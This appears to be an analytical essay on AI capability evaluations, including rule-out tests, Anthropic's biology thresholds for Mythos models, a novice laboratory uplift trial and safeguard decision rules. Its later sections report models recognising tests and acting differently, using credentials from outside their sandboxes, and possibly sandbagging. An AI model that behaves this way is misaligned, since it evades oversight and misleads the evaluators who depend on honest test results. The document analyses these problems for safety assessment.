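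Models can still give people ideas without designing a whole evaluation. Piper found that two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, sometimes suggested further experiments that Piper had not thought of.

### Would a person recognise an unfamiliar ability?

People can recognise many abilities without understanding how they work. To check whether a model can identify who wrote a text, a tester needs only recent texts that the model hasn't seen and whose authors the tester knows. Slatter could tell that a model was good at chess by having it play.

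Scoring an ability is much harder when nobody can say what a good result looks like. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as scientist, it asked GPT-4o to invent a language for a species that lives in dark water and navigates by echoes. In GPT-4o's language, the number of pulses shows quantity and the direction of an echo shows distance. Lu and colleagues call the design coherent, but acknowledge that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively. A reader can see that the language is imaginative, but would have trouble telling whether it is good or brilliant.

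An unfamiliar ability may also look like a mistake, as in Manheim's example of the cancer that no doctor can see. Testers who keep only surprising successes would discard such a case, so they should also keep confident answers that experts rejected and recheck them when the outcome is known.

The novelty filter can also miss abilities because it compares descriptions of tasks, not what the subject does with them. If a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary poem, a request for a poem would still look like any other, so the scientist would probably discard the task before the subject attempted it.

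### Do models share our blind spots?

Lu and colleagues ran the search with different pairs of models, for 5,000 rounds each:

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks found | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% |

The number of tasks more than doubled with a different scientist but hardly changed with a different subject. The count therefore depends mostly on the range of tasks the scientist can come up with and how strictly it judges novelty. Claude's tasks covered most of the same areas as GPT-4o's and added stranger ones, such as biology inspired by quantum physics.

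Even after 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new. Lu and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the search had not found all of GPT-4o's abilities. But a rate of zero would have shown only that the scientist had run out of ideas. Repeated runs also ended with similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues see as evidence of a stable picture of the subject. However, a scientist that missed the same abilities every time would also produce similar collections.

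Tasks developed on one model can also give a misleading picture of another. Llama 3 8B did worse than GPT-4o on nearly every group of tasks from GPT-4o's exploration of itself, and Llama's abilities looked like a subset of GPT-4o's. But the scientist had developed those tasks by watching GPT-4o, so they were unlikely to reveal anything that only Llama could do.

Using several scientists, as Lu and colleagues recommend, should therefore find more abilities. Comparing their findings could also give a rough estimate of how many abilities remain unfound, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 100 abilities and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The first search found half of the abilities in the second, so it probably found about half of all the abilities. That puts the total at about 200. The two searches found 140 between them, so they missed about 60.

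The estimate assumes the searches are independent, but language models learn from much the same human writing, and the leading ones often make the same mistakes. The calculation leaves out any ability that no model would think to test, so the true total could be much higher than 200. Including human experts and ordinary users would make the searches more independent, but they have read much of the same writing too.

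## What can safety decisions rest on when tests cannot rule an ability out?

Before releasing a model, a company may want evidence that the model could not help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so testers use rule-out tests. They choose an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If the model fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the ability.

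The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Suppose experts believe that novices can't make such weapons because they lack laboratory skills. Testers can check whether a model can guide novices through laboratory procedures. If it can't, the lack of skills would remain an obstacle even if everyone had the model. A model that can guide them isn't necessarily dangerous, because other obstacles may remain.

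Failing the easier test is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the chance from 20% to 0.6%, but a pass raises it only to 29%. Once models have improved so much that 95% of those without the ability also pass, a pass raises the chance from 20% to only 21%.

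### From failed tests to expert judgement

Companies can skip most of this testing for a model that is weaker than one they already consider safe, but the strongest models have no such model to be compared with. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show how the safety evidence for its strongest models has changed.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers biology questions, virology tasks, trials with people and expert red teaming. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give people with basic training significant help with biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

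In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview using automated tests, expert red teaming and two trials of how much the model helped people. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons found it useful but incapable of new insights, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic also judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that it had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research (*Section 1* of the same summary). Progress had been faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the difference to causes other than AI doing the research.

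Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

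MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the decision depended mostly on red-teaming exercises in which the model failed to show strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the group knew of was an RNA sequence design test from May. Experts can notice weaknesses that an automated test would miss, but their verdicts are harder for outsiders to repeat.

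The threshold's wording has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer one, a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to set a higher threshold. Readers comparing two system cards therefore need to check whether "not crossed" refers to the same standard in both.

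To assess a model's ability to do AI research, companies can compare it with their own staff. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. Companies can also survey their staff, as OpenAI did when it asked researchers what they would give up to keep its agents. Employees see how models perform at real work, but they may misjudge how much the models help, and their employer wants to release its product.

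Outside testers have less of a stake in the release. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but wasn't certain. Some of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including the claim that the model solved most of a set of internal research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. Outside testers can interpret such evidence independently, but they can't fully check it without access to the tasks and results.

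### The biology decision on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes much of the evidence. In one exercise, people used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Experts then graded the participants' reports.

The model clearly helped. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But these figures are opinions, not measurements of a group that worked without the model.

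Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2 rests on the quality of the reports. None scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered. That weakness is relevant because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts. But participants had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so a better set-up might have produced better reports.

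Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have carried the model over the threshold. But nobody had said which result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The estimated saving in working days had risen by 79% since Opus 5.5 without triggering the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether another rise of that size would trigger it.

Mowshowitz also expects that some future model will improve abruptly, or that someone will find a way round the failures of judgement, and doubts that tests like these would detect the change in advance. This doubt seems justified. If a model could produce a feasible plan in one attempt out of 20, there would still be about a 19% chance that 32 separate attempts would all fail. There were probably fewer than 32 attempts, because the participants worked in teams. A user might also discover a better way of prompting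 the model months after the exercise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own assessment of misaligned AI, which is that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people instead of asking them to guess. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

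The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or human guidance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the individual tasks, the group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,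 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

So the models may still have helped. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It provides better evidence against a very large benefit, since the interval's upper limit is 2.62.

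Models helped novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to see whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

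The result does not show how much later models would help. The trial mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, so a model that got these right would remove one of the main obstacles. Novices may also have become better at using AI since the trial, when 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

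The trial is even less informative about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. It tested whether AI helps novices carry out known procedures, which bears on CB-1, while CB-2 concerns experts with resources who want to develop something new.

### Results depend on elicitation

If a model genuinely completes the tasks it gets credit for, its test result is a lower bound on what it can do, because it might complete the tasks it failed if testers gave it different prompts, different tools or a larger computing budget. An early version of GPT-3, for example, solved far more arithmetic problems after a one-sentence change to the prompt.

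Poor elicitation especially weakens a rule-out test. In the example with a 20% prior, a failure lowered the chance that the model had the dangerous ability to 0.6%, because a model with the ability would almost never fail. If poor prompting made such a model fail 20% of the time, the chance after a failure would be 11%.

Refusals can hide ability too. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests but did well on the rest. A model that refuses half the questions and answers 80% of the others correctly scores only 40%. Testers can leave out the refused questions, but the score will be misleading if those questions were harder or easier than the rest. Testing a version of the model without safeguards gives better evidence of what it could do if someone later got round them.

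Testers also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview and found it about as good at cyberattacks as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. With Mythos 5.2, however, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model.

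Testers can raise the lower bound on a model's ability by allowing more attempts, improving the tools or training the model on similar tasks, but they can't know when they have reached the model's limit. A safety decision based on a model failing a test should therefore include a record of how hard the testers tried, including how many attempts they allowed and how much they spent.

### When a model suspects a test

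*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the institute's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do. This doesn't mean that the model was 96% certain or that it changed its behaviour, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

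Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it misbehave about 1.4% of the time. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there 9.1% of the time. Testers could discover the difference by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, but only 4 of every 100 test runs would be of the second kind.

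Anthropic looked for effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour by examining the model's internal workings. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other results for it.

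In more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside its test environment 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, or the newer model may have behaved better because it suspected more often that it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that the company also relies on monitoring during training and reviews of transcripts from internal use.

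*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos has acted on an awareness of being tested without any trace of it in its written reasoning, so counting the cases in which a model mentions a test isn't enough to tell how often it recognises one. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also fail on purpose, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. Its failure would then not rule the ability out.

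### Three ways to act without an answer

When tests cannot settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, a company can assume that it does, extrapolate from earlier models with a safety margin, or wait for positive evidence. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the expected harm if it does and the company takes no precautions, s the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worth having if

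p · s · H > C

If the harm would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the safeguards are worth having whenever p is above 0.02%. Even the failed test in the first example left a probability of 0.6%. So when a catastrophe is possible, a company may need safeguards even if its tests suggest that the ability is absent. However, H and C are hard to estimate, and they fall on different people.

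Anthropic acts partly on the assumption that the ability is present. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against known and new weapons with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model reached only CB-1. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

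This policy mostly hinders harmless research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that research too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The policy could also last indefinitely, because tests may never show that the ability is absent.

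Extrapolating from trends lets a company prepare before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, either observed or expected. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz argues that it had already met the threshold. One estimate put the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because this is so close to the threshold, a safety margin would have led the company to treat the threshold as met earlier.

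The main weakness of extrapolation is that it needs a reliable measure and a steady trend. Suppose a company wants safeguards ready before models can complete 100-hour tasks. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, which would leave about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. But the estimate's upper limit was 66 hours, which would leave less than three months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February that seemed much too low, and Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that no solid trend remained for ruling out full automation of AI research soon. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity also depend on guessing which abilities will appear at levels no model has reached. A wide margin protects against such errors, but it brings restrictions forward, so it is nearly as burdensome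 as assuming the ability is present.

Waiting for positive evidence avoids restricting models that turn out to be harmless, and it gives companies a concrete result to act on. The drawback is delay. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, in the month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Evidence can also arrive too suddenly for companies to prepare, as when GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy network after GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. If the first clear evidence is an attack, the company may be unable to undo the harm.

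Waiting is reasonable when the possible harm is small, quickly visible and reversible. It is hard to defend for biological weapons, where it is better to assume the ability is present and narrow the safeguards as evidence shows which requests are harmless. Extrapolation suits abilities that grow steadily and that testers can still measure. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how many obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. If, before testing, companies published the results that would trigger each level, they would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knows what score would have been too high.
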